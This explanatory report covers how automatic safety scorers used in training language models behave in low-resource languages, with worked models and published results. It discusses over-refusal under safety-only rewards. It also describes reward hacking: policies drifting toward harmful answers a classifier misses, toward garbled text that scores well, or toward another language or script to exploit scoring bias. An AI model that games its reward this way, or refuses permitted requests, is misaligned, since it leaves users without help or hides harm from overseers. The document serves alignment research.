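# Harmlessness rewards and safety judges in low-resource languages

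## How safety training scores answers, and what counts as an error

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. After this first stage of training, it only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Part of this training aims at harmlessness, so the assistant should refuse to help someone build a bomb but still answer a chemistry student. A training run produces far more answers than people could read, so automatic systems do much of the grading. A safety scorer is any automatic system that rates an answer for harmfulness, either during training or in later testing.

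Scorers learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless answers, which are far easier to find in English than in most other languages. But assistants reply in whatever language the user writes, and it is an open question how well a scorer detects harm in Swahili or Bengali.

### The training loop

The standard recipe goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. Developers first train the model on sample questions and answers, until it replies to a question instead of continuing it. Next they collect comparisons, in which people mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and train a scorer on them. The last step is a loop, which often runs over thousands of batches of prompts or more:

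1. The developers draw a prompt from a training set.
2. The model in training generates one or more candidate answers. Researchers call this model the policy, because it is in effect a rule for choosing answers.
3. The scorer gives each answer a number, the reward.
4. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a high reward become more likely and answers with a low reward less likely.

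The change to the parameters θ is proportional to Ψ · ∇ log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which y becomes more likely. Ψ sets how far to move, and a negative Ψ reverses the direction. In many algorithms, Ψ is roughly the answer's reward minus the average reward. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one prompt, and the scorer gives one of them 1 and the other seven 0. The average is 0.125, so Ψ is +0.875 for the first answer and −0.125 for each of the others. If all eight had received the same score, Ψ would be zero for every answer and the prompt would not change the policy.

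Developers also keep a frozen copy of the model from before the loop and subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from that copy. This limits the damage from a bad reward, but nothing in the loop checks whether the reward was right. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective", and when a scorer makes mistakes in one language, the policy can learn habits from them in that language.

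Some developers leave out the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Automatic scoring is often still involved, though, because many developers now use a language model to decide which answer in each pair is better.

### Reward models, harm classifiers and model judges

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that training can use directly. It is usually based on the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. This loss is 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points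 and 2.13 when it trails by two. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a reward model has no built-in threshold above which an answer is safe. Because both answers in a pair reply to the same prompt, this training also doesn't determine how a score on an English prompt compares with a score on a Swahili one.

A harm classifier (also called a guard model or guardrail) sorts prompts or answers into categories. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a typical recent one. It takes a written safety policy, a list of harm categories and the conversation. It returns one of three labels (safe, controversial or unsafe), the category of any harm and, for an answer, whether it is a refusal. There is more than one way to turn this output into a reward. The Qwen Team tried the simplest, which gives 1 if the classifier labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer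 safe, and 0 otherwise. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses the probabilities behind the label, with a reward of p(safe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe)). If the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.2, the reward is 0.75, so a borderline answer gets an intermediate reward.

A model judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. It takes a rubric, the user's request and one or two answers, and writes a verdict that a script converts into a number or a preference. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used this method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wrote rules for good and bad behaviour (for example, a refusal should not be judgmental) and had a language model grade answers against them as part of the reward. Developers who change their safety policy can edit the rules, which may save them from paying people to label data again. However, Lambert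 notes that model judges tend to score lower than purpose-built reward models on tests designed for reward models.

### Counting the errors

A scorer can go wrong in two directions. It can pass a harmful answer as safe, which is a missed harm (a false negative), or flag a harmless prompt or answer as unsafe, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Suppose people have labelled 500 answers, and a scorer then rates the same 500:

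| | Scorer flags as unsafe | Scorer passes as safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say harmful | 60 | 40 (missed harm) | 100 |
| People say harmless | 20 (false alarms) | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 80 | 420 | 500 |

Four measures follow from these invented counts:

- Recall is the share of harmful answers that the scorer catches: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags: 20 / 400 = 5%.
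- Precision is the share of its flags that are correct: 60 / 80 = 75%.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67, which papers often print as 67.

F1 is the figure studies report most often, but it is awkward for comparing languages because scorers that make different errors can have the same F1. Suppose a test set has 100 harmful and 400 harmless answers. A scorer that catches 60 of the harmful answers and flags 20 harmless ones has a recall of 60% and a precision of 75%. A second scorer that catches 75 and flags 50 has a recall of 75% and a precision of 60%. Both have an F1 of 67, although the first errs towards leniency and the second towards strictness. The Qwen Team's tables list F1 scores by language, so readers can't tell from them whether the classifier misses harmful answers in a given language or flags harmless ones. F1 also depends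 on the mix of the test set. If the first scorer judged 4,000 harmless answers instead of 400, at the same false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag 200. Its precision would fall to 23% and its F1 to 33, even though the scorer had not changed.

The usual measure for reward models is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. A model that orders 130 of 200 pairs correctly has an accuracy of 65%, while random guessing would give about 50%. A related measure, the implicit reward gap, applies to the policy itself. It is how much more likely a safe answer is under the policy than an unsafe answer to the same prompt, interpreted as a difference in reward.

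Kappa measures agreement between two raters, such as a model judge and a person, after correcting for chance. In the table, the scorer and the people agree on 440 of 500 answers, or 0.88. But both call most answers harmless (84% and 80%), so they would agree on 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.704 of them even if they labelled at random in those proportions. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

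All of these measures treat somebody's labels as the truth, but labellers follow different policies. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard, an earlier classifier, matched the labels of one public test set well but was far too strict for another. In response, they added a "controversial" label, which can be counted as unsafe for a strict scorer or as safe for a loose one. Some apparent errors in a new language may be disagreements about policy, which is another reason to get labels from people who speak it.

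### Refusals and unusable answers

Even a perfectly accurate harm classifier would approve a refusal to explain how to bake bread, because the refusal is harmless and the classifier measures only harm. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and a reward based only on safety can encourage it.

The Qwen Team ran the experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small model. With the plain 1-or-0 safety reward, the model's refusal rate when answering without a reasoning stage rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones, and it is unclear from the report which of them the rate covers. If it covers all 2,210, the model refused at least about 135 harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. If it covers only the harmful prompts, it is not evidence of over-refusal. However, the training prompts came only from harmful categories, so the reward did not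 discourage the model from refusing everything.

The team's remedy was a hybrid reward. A second reward model scores each answer for helpfulness, and that score is the reward unless the classifier labels the answer unsafe or a refusal. The reward is then capped at −10 for an unsafe answer and −5 for a refusal. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%. WildGuard, which was not used in training, rated 98.1% of the answers safe, while a large model judge rated 86.5% safe. The two automatic scorers differed by more than eleven points on the same model and test set, which is a good reason to distrust any single safety rate. The hybrid reward also penalises every refusal, including those a safety policy would want.

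Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a gentler design, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. One score between 0 and 1 measures how well the answer follows the written safety policy, another measures helpfulness, and the reward is their product. With made-up values, detailed bomb instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative might get a reward of 0.6, since the helpfulness score also credits indirect help. Scoring answers this way is harder than detecting harm, because the scorer has to tell a useful refusal from a useless one in whatever language the answer is written.

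Human labels can carry the same bias. Mu and colleagues warn that if the people who compare answers don't get precise instructions, the data may make a model overly cautious. Tests of reward models therefore need both pairs where refusing is right and pairs where answering is right. A model that preferred every refusal would score 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second, and its 50% average would look like random guessing. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, reports different kinds of safety pair in separate columns for similar reasons.

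Outside English, a third outcome becomes common, an unusable answer that neither refuses nor helps. Such an answer may wander off topic, be garbled or show no grasp of the request. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that models tend to give less relevant answers in low-resource languages because they follow instructions less well there. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that current benchmarks treat safety as a yes-or-no matter of refusal, and that they often confuse safety with grammatical failure in languages a model barely knows.

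How garbled answers are counted can greatly change the harmful-answer rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests in some language, a model answers 10 harmfully, refuses 50 and produces garble for 40. The rate is 10%. A scorer that counts everything except refusals as harmful would report 50%, and a researcher who drops the garbled answers first would get 10 out of 60, or 17%. Training has the opposite problem, because a reward based only on safety gives garbled answers full marks.

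### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two national languages, one with about 29 million native speakers and the other with about 18 million. The first has 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in two large catalogues of language data, while the second has 5,500 articles and 2 entries. The paper sorts the world's languages into six classes, using Wikipedia pages as a measure of raw text and catalogue entries as a measure of labelled data.

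| Class | Example languages | Number of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Swahili, Amharic | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Bengali | about 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Korean, Vietnamese | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Joshi and colleagues put 1.13% of all languages, or about 28, in class 3. Class 0 languages have almost no text of any kind, class 3 languages have plenty of raw text but few labelled datasets, and class 5 languages have plenty of both.

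Other researchers classify languages differently. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) considers the Joshi classes alongside ten classes from Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. Safety studies often just pick a handful of languages. For *MPO* (2025), a method for multilingual safety training, the researchers chose six languages by the availability of resources. They treated English as the dominant language for Llama and Gemma, and both English and Chinese as dominant for Qwen. "Low-resource" may therefore mean Bengali in one paper and Zulu in another, and results for Bengali may not apply to Zulu.

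A language's class also doesn't predict how much training data a particular scorer had in that language. Chinese and English make up 48.5% of the 1.19 million examples on which the Qwen Team trained its classifier. Indonesian, a class 3 language, makes up 5.4%, while German, in class 5, makes up only 3.0%. All languages beyond the thirteen largest in the data together make up 5.6%, although the team offers the classifier for 119 languages and dialects. Much of the material outside the main languages is machine-translated because multilingual safety data were scarce.

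Research on LLM safety also concentrates on English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and excluded the 28% that were about something else. Four pairs of annotators each labelled a shared batch of 20, with an average kappa of 0.81 on whether a paper covered any language besides English. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and 50.6% of them don't state which language they studied. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Afrikaans appeared in a single paper, along with some thirty other languages.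 The counts are rough because the review leaves out machine-learning conferences and unreviewed preprints. Yong, Ermis and colleagues chose ACL venues because they expected the widest range of languages there, so a broader sample might well be more skewed towards English.

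## How scoring errors in one language become behaviour in that language

A small model of the training loop shows which scoring mistakes in a language lead to which behaviour. All of its numbers are invented for illustration, and it leaves out much of real training.

### A worked model

The policy receives a request and either answers it or refuses. A refusal earns a reward of 0, and an answer earns 1, minus a penalty k if a harm classifier flags it. In a given language, the classifier flags a harmful answer with probability t and a harmless answer with probability f, so it misses more harm when t is low and raises more false alarms when f is high.

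On average, answering a harmful request earns 1 − kt. Refusing earns 0, so the policy gains by refusing only if 1 − kt is negative, which means t > 1/k. In the same way, it gains by refusing harmless requests if f > 1/k. With k = 2, the threshold for both is 0.5, and three languages with different classifier errors come out as follows:

- In English, t is 0.9 and f is 0.05. A harmful answer earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 on average and a harmless one earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The best policy refuses only the harmful requests.
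- In a missed-harm language, t is 0.4 and f is 0.05. A harmful answer earns 0.2, which beats refusing, so the best policy answers everything.
- In a false-alarm language, t is 0.95 and f is 0.6. A harmless answer earns −0.2, so the best policy refuses everything.

No single penalty k works for both languages with faulty scoring. In the missed-harm language, refusing harmful requests yields more reward than answering them only if k is above 2.5. In the false-alarm language, answering harmless requests yields more reward than refusing them only if k is below about 1.7. In English, the reward favours the right behaviour for any k between about 1.1 and 20, so a developer who tuned the penalty on English alone would not notice the problem. A separate k for each language would work, but only if the developer had measured t and f in each one.

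### Adding the penalty for drift

Real policies rarely become all-or-nothing, partly because developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives the policy that does best under this penalty:

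π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the starting model, r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the starting model refuses half the time, the trained policy refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r/β)), where r is the average reward for answering. With β = 0.5, a harmful request in English gives r/β = −1.6 and a refusal probability of 1 / (1 + 0.20), or 83%.

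| Language | Reward for a harmful answer | Refuses harmful requests | Reward for a harmless answer | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.8 | 83% | 0.9 | 14% |
| Missed harm | 0.2 | 40% | 0.9 | 14% |
| False alarms | −0.9 | 86% | −0.2 | 60% |

The starting model refused 50% of harmful requests in every language. Safety training therefore made the policy less safe in the missed-harm language.

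A weaker penalty makes these differences larger. As β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and the all-or-nothing result returns. Repeated training has a similar effect if each round uses the last round's policy as its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, n rounds at strength β end up where a single round at β/n would. In the worked model, two rounds would raise the refusal rate for harmful requests to 96% in English and lower it to 31% in the missed-harm language. After four rounds, the English rate would be above 99% and the other would be 17%. These figures may overstate the damage, because in the paper's experiments the equivalence held for the reward model's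 scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated rounds than with a weaker penalty.

### Refusals that the scorer misses

In the worked model, a refusal always earns 0. A real reward has to detect refusals, and that detection can also fail in some languages. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of rewards for safety questions about images, detected refusals with a fixed list of eleven phrases such as "i'm sorry" and "unable to", none of which would match a refusal written in Swahili.

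If the detector misses a refusal with probability m, refusing earns m on average instead of 0. In a language where the harm classifier works as well as it does in English but the detector misses every refusal (m = 1), a harmless answer still earns 0.9, but a refusal earns 1. With the drift penalty, the policy then refuses 55% of harmless requests, compared with 14% in English.

The same fault can hide missed harm. If t is 0.4 and m is 1, a harmful answer earns 0.2 and a refusal earns 1. Refusing earns 0.8 more, as in English, so the policy refuses 83% of harmful requests. On a test made up only of harmful requests, the policy would look as safe as it does in English, even though it also refuses 55% of harmless requests.

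Some published rewards depend almost entirely on this component. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) sorts training prompts into harmful and sensitive ones in advance and scores replies with Qwen3Guard. On a sensitive prompt, a safe reply earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0. Leaving aside smaller penalties for other faults, an answer earns 1.5, or 1.0 if the classifier wrongly flags it, while a refusal earns 0.5. In the worked model's terms, k is only 0.5, so no rate of false alarms could make refusing score higher than answering. But if Qwen3Guard missed every refusal in some language, refusing would also earn 1.5, and even a few false alarms would then make it the better choice.

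It is unclear how well Qwen3Guard recognises refusals outside English. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives refusal-detection results for two English test sets, XSTest and WildGuardTest, where the 4B version caught 98.9% and 98.4% of refusals. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, trained its own refusal detector on data in ten African languages and English translations. A developer would need a similar detector before relying on a refusal penalty in those languages.

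Even in English, a refusal penalty doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with a commercial judge called Jev, which returns the probability that an answer is harmful or a refusal. On harmless prompts, the reward was 1 minus the probability of a refusal. On a test of borderline but harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in another, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell in both runs.

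### Unusable answers

A harm classifier doesn't flag garbled text, so in the worked model an unusable garbled answer earns the full reward of 1, more than any refusal or flagged answer. Checking answers against a list of refusal phrases won't catch this either.

How much this matters depends on how often the starting model produces unusable replies. Suppose the classifier is equally good in two languages (t = 0.9), and the starting model splits its usable replies to harmful requests evenly between answers and refusals. Training with β = 0.5 raises the share of unusable replies from 2% to 20% in English, and from 20% to 75% in a language the model barely knows. Harmful answers would then make up 13% of replies in English but only 4% in the weaker language, so a safety test that counted only harmful answers would rate the model as safer in the weaker language, where most of its replies are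 unusable.

Giving garbled text a helpfulness score of 0 would remove most of this incentive, but the scorer would have to recognise it in the weaker language. Unusable replies in that language would still rise from 20% to 29%, because training makes harmful answers rarer and the other kinds of reply then make up a larger share.

Reinforcement learning can produce mixed-language text when nothing in the reward discourages it. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions of a reasoning model, trained on mathematics and coding problems, often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The developers translated a tenth of the problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when a language classifier found that the whole exchange was in one language. They report that this was enough to keep the model close to the user's language. But language classifiers can also be wrong. *Efficient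 Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model called M-Thinker that answered a Thai mathematics question correctly, but in a barely readable mixture of English and Chinese. The language detector put the probability that the response was Thai at more than 99.9999%. Neither case involved a safety reward, but a safety reward that ignores readability would also allow such text.

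Some checks don't require a scorer that understands the language. The image-safety study that used the list of refusal phrases also deducted 0.3 from the reward when fewer than 30% of the tokens in an answer were distinct. Checks like this catch repetition but not fluent nonsense. In the worked model, a 0.3 deduction would also leave a repetitive answer with a reward of 0.7, which is still higher than the reward for refusing.

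### When a constant bias matters

A scorer may be uniformly harsher or more lenient in one language. Suppose a reward model gives every Bengali answer three points less than it would give the same answer in English. If every candidate answer to a Bengali prompt is in Bengali, the bias changes nothing, because all the candidates lose the same three points. *Direct Preference Optimization* states more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. Average scores by language are therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn.

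The first of two exceptions arises when the policy can choose the language of its reply. Answers to the same prompt then receive different amounts of bias, so the policy can gain by switching languages. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a model that covers English and eight Indic languages, using rewards for mathematics, structured data, workplace tasks and multiple-choice questions. When some answers to a prompt were in Latin script and others were not, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more on average. In the worked model, a lead of that size would move a policy from an even split to 58% Latin script with β = 0.5, and to 97% with β = 0.05. Raj and colleagues call the difference an association, because answers in the two scripts may also have differed in correctness or length.

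The policy can switch in the other direction too. When Raj and colleagues used only Indic training data and an Indic-only reward, the model began to answer English prompts in Indic script as well, so they kept English prompts as 9.9% of the final mixture. That mixture also included a reward for answering in the right script, but the share of answers that did so still fell from 95.1% to 84.6% on a translated instruction-following test. These weren't safety rewards, but a harm classifier that flags text for its non-Latin script, like one in the next section, could push a policy towards English in the same way.

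The second exception arises when the reward uses a fixed cutoff. Suppose a classifier flags any answer with a harm score above 0. In English, harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2. In another language, every score is three points lower, so harmful answers score −1 and harmless ones −5. The classifier still ranks the answers perfectly but flags none of the harmful ones. A reward based on the raw scores would be unaffected.

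The Qwen Team's hybrid reward also sets fixed caps of −10 for an unsafe answer and −5 for a refusal, which leave a helpfulness score unchanged if it is already lower. If a harmful answer in English has a helpfulness score of 3 and a refusal has 0, the caps change these to −10 and −5, so the refusal gets the higher reward. If the helpfulness model scored everything in another language 12 points lower, the same two responses would start at −9 and −12. The cap would lower the harmful answer to −10 and leave the refusal at −12, so the harmful answer would get the higher reward. A bias that large may be unrealistic, but the example shows that the order can flip even when the harm classifier and refusal detector make no mistakes.

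### Accuracy and the size of score differences

A reward model whose pairwise accuracy is close to 50% in a language can't reliably rank answers in that language, so training on it is unlikely to teach the policy much that is useful. High accuracy isn't enough either, because accuracy measures only whether the better answer scored higher, and training also depends on the size of the gap between the scores.

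Suppose two reward models both prefer the safe answer every time. One scores the safe answer 0.9 and the unsafe answer 0.1, while the other scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Starting from an even split, with β = 0.5, training on the first model leads to the safe answer 83% of the time, and training on the second leads to it only 51% of the time. A mostly accurate reward model can also make the policy less safe. If it scores the safe answer 0.02 higher on nine prompts out of ten and 0.8 lower on the tenth, its accuracy is 90%, but the policy ends up choosing the safe answer 47.6% of the time, down from 50%.

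Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked this out in general in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They focus on reward variance, the average squared distance of rewards from their mean, over the answers the policy is likely to give. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 100, the minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower to train with than one that gets almost every pair wrong. The second proof uses a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters are consistent with it.

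Razin and colleagues add that benchmark accuracy can mislead if the benchmark's answers differ from those the policy writes. This seems a particular risk in low-resource languages, where a test set may contain clean translations while the policy's own answers may be clumsy. The *MPO* study measured a margin of this kind, the implicit reward gap, in the policy itself. Its figures appear later, alongside training experiments with reward models whose accuracy was near chance.

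Coarse scores also produce more ties, from which the policy learns nothing. Lee and colleagues compared using Jev's probability as the reward with rounding it to 0 or 1. In the Llama runs, 92% of the harmful prompts produced eight identical scores with the rounded reward, against 70–75% with the probability itself. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar limit outside safety. Its reward tracked the true accuracy of a small model's answers about twice as closely as a standard judge did, but the improvement only partly carried over to the policy. On some prompts, both rewards gave almost no usable signal.

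Many developers discard prompts whose sample answers all get the same score, and this could change the mix of languages in training. The Qwen Team, for example, dropped prompts when its classifier rated all eight sample answers the same way. Suppose that half the prompts are in English and half in another language, and that 60% of the English prompts get mixed scores but only 15% of the others do. After filtering, English makes up 80% of the training data. If the classifier passed every answer in some language, that language would drop out of safety training. Raj and colleagues used a similar filter and couldn't reconstruct their own final mixture, because their logs didn't identify the discarded prompts.

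Some training algorithms normalise the rewards for each prompt by dividing them by their standard deviation, so a set of scores that differ by 0.01 can produce updates as large as a set that differ by 0.4. This helps if the small differences are real, but in a language that the scorer handles poorly they may well be noise, and the policy is then trained on that noise as strongly as it would be on real differences. To limit this, Raj and colleagues never divided by less than 0.05 in their Indic-focused run. In the Indic instruction-following task, 44% of prompts had a standard deviation below that floor.

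### Where the worked model is too simple

In the worked model, each flag is random. A real classifier tends to catch some versions of a harmful answer every time and miss others every time. Suppose that it always flags 90% of the ways to write a harmful answer in English and always passes the other 10%. The average t is still 0.9, but the policy can now move towards the versions that pass. At the start, harmful answers that the classifier passes make up 5% of replies to harmful requests. After full training at β = 0.5, they make up 40%, and the refusal rate is 54% instead of 83%. In the missed-harm language, 81% of replies would be harmful answers that the classifier passes.

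The real effect looks much smaller. Lee and colleagues tracked answers that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. With Jev's probability as the reward, these answers became rarer in all 11 runs, although in most runs they made up a growing share of the remaining harm. With the rounded reward, they became more common in both runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Even these figures may overstate the problem, because in a human audit of two of the runs that used the probability, people judged only 13.3% of a similar group of answers harmful. The two annotators often disagreed, however (kappa 0.21).

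Errors also vary by prompt, which a single t or f for a whole language can't show. A classifier with an average t of 0.4 might catch 80% of harmful answers on half of all topics and none on the other half. The policy would then refuse harmful requests on the first half and answer them on the second, but the model without a drift penalty, given only the average, predicts that it will answer all of them. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, passed harm under the rounded reward rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points in the two runs on medical and mental-health prompts. On the remaining prompts it rose by 1.1 and 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

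Finally, the worked model treats languages as separate, while a real policy uses the same parameters for all of them. Good English training may therefore carry over to a language with a poor scorer, or errors in that language may spread to English. A policy can also behave differently in different languages. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model trained to answer one set of science questions and refuse another when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on the set that the model refused in English. The model shifted towards Chinese reasoning on both sets, although the reward did not depend on language, and its results on the other set collapsed. The researchers had deliberately built in the link between language and refusal, so the experiment shows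 only that such a link can exist and that a reward can affect behaviour through it.

### What the later evidence can test

In the worked model, each fault should produce a different pattern. Missed harm should reduce refusals of harmful requests and leave refusals of harmless ones about where they are in English. False alarms should mainly increase refusals of harmless requests. A refusal detector that misses refusals should have the same effect, but without a high false-positive rate in the classifier. Unusable answers should increase during training, especially in languages where the starting model is weak. Telling these faults apart requires tests with both harmful and harmless requests, and a separate count of unusable answers.

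A high harmful-answer rate in Swahili could come from a bad scorer or from a starting model that had learned little about refusing in Swahili, and measurements of the finished model alone can't show which. Suppose a language has a scorer as good as the English one, but the starting model refuses only 10% of harmful requests there instead of 50%. After training with β = 0.5, the policy would refuse 35%, close to the 40% in the missed-harm language.

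The best evidence would come from experiments that start from one model, change only the scorer, and measure each language before and after training. They could also test whether the change in each language follows the size of the scorer's margins more closely than the scorer's accuracy. These experiments would need several runs, because chance alone can produce large differences. With WildGuard as the reward, Lee and colleagues' Llama model refused 59% of borderline prompts in one run and 20% in another that differed only in its random seed.

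## Harm classifiers and reward models on labelled test sets, by language

Researchers can estimate the worked model's t and f, the rates at which a classifier flags harmful and harmless answers, by running the classifier on human-labelled texts. Several groups have done this in languages other than English, including Hindi, Wolof and Ewe, but many publish only F1 scores.

An F1 score is easier to interpret next to the score of a classifier that flags every text as harmful. Such a classifier has a recall of 100%, and its precision is p, the share of test texts that are harmful, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). This is 67% when half of the texts are harmful and 100% when all of them are. A classifier can therefore score 90% in a language without distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones, if at least 82% of the test texts are harmful.

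### Classifiers trained on translated data

PolyGuard, a family of classifiers from 2025, covers 17 languages, none of them African. Its 1.9 million training examples and its test set, PolyGuardPrompts, which has about 29,000 items, both combine human-checked machine translations of an English safety dataset with real conversations between people and chatbots in many languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a rival classifier from the company Astroware AI, gives F1 scores on the test set's prompts of 83.8, 87.1 and 86.0 for the PolyGuard versions with 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. These scores are probably inflated, because the training and test data came from the same process.

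In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages with labelled data in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that had already learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages, and sorted the languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them. They picked one or two well-resourced languages from each group, translated 30,000 labelled English examples into them and trained on the result. The table gives F1 scores for the larger CREST model in English and in 11 low-resource languages absent from its labelled training data. All the non-English test texts are machine translations.

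| Language | Average F1 over six test sets | F1 on JailbreakBench requests only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3 | 78.1 |
| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |

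The averages are weak evidence that almost nothing is lost outside English, because three of the six test sets (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and RedTeam-2K) contain only harmful requests, and a classifier can raise its score on them simply by flagging more. JailbreakBench's set has as many harmless requests as harmful ones, and flagging everything would score 67 there. The larger CREST model scores 68.6 on this set in Thai. The smaller one scores 62.4 in Thai and 66.4 in Hausa, which is no better than flagging everything.

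The same pattern appears in Bansal and Mishra's other multilingual tests. The larger model scores 93.3 on MultiJail, which contains only harmful requests. The English original of XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. On the multilingual version, the model scores 69.8, while flagging every prompt would score 62. These scores are averages over all the languages in each set, so they don't show which languages lower the scores.

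Two further tests use material that was not translated from standard English benchmarks. IndicSafe contains prompts written for Indian languages, and the larger CREST model scores 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on English translations of them. The gap is small, though the mix of harmful and harmless prompts may again partly explain both good scores. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which covers regional norms, the larger model scores only 56.8, below the smaller model's 69.4, although the larger model does better on most of the translated sets. Bansal and Mishra take this as a sign that translated tests overstate performance. However, they also ran English-only classifiers on Cultural Kaleidoscope, so its text is probably in English, and unfamiliar norms may explain the low score more than language does.

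### Tests built for African languages

Gaikwad's short paper *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a study of African languages, for "sharp F1 drops in English-centric guardrails" once prompts are fully localised. *UbuntuGuard* began with questions that health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for that setting. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations for each question, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one. Google Translate put the policies and conversations into ten languages, so the test set covers local subjects in wording machine-translated from English.

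The test set has 2,307 items: 435 in Swahili, 345 in Ewe, 318 in Zulu, 313 in Akan, 278 in Hausa, 263 in Xhosa, 144 in Yoruba, 98 in Igbo, 74 in Luganda and 39 in Nyanja. Abdullahi and colleagues ran 15 models on them in three conditions. These are some of the F1 scores, averaged over languages:

| Model | English conversation, English policy | African conversation, English policy | African conversation, African policy |
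|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
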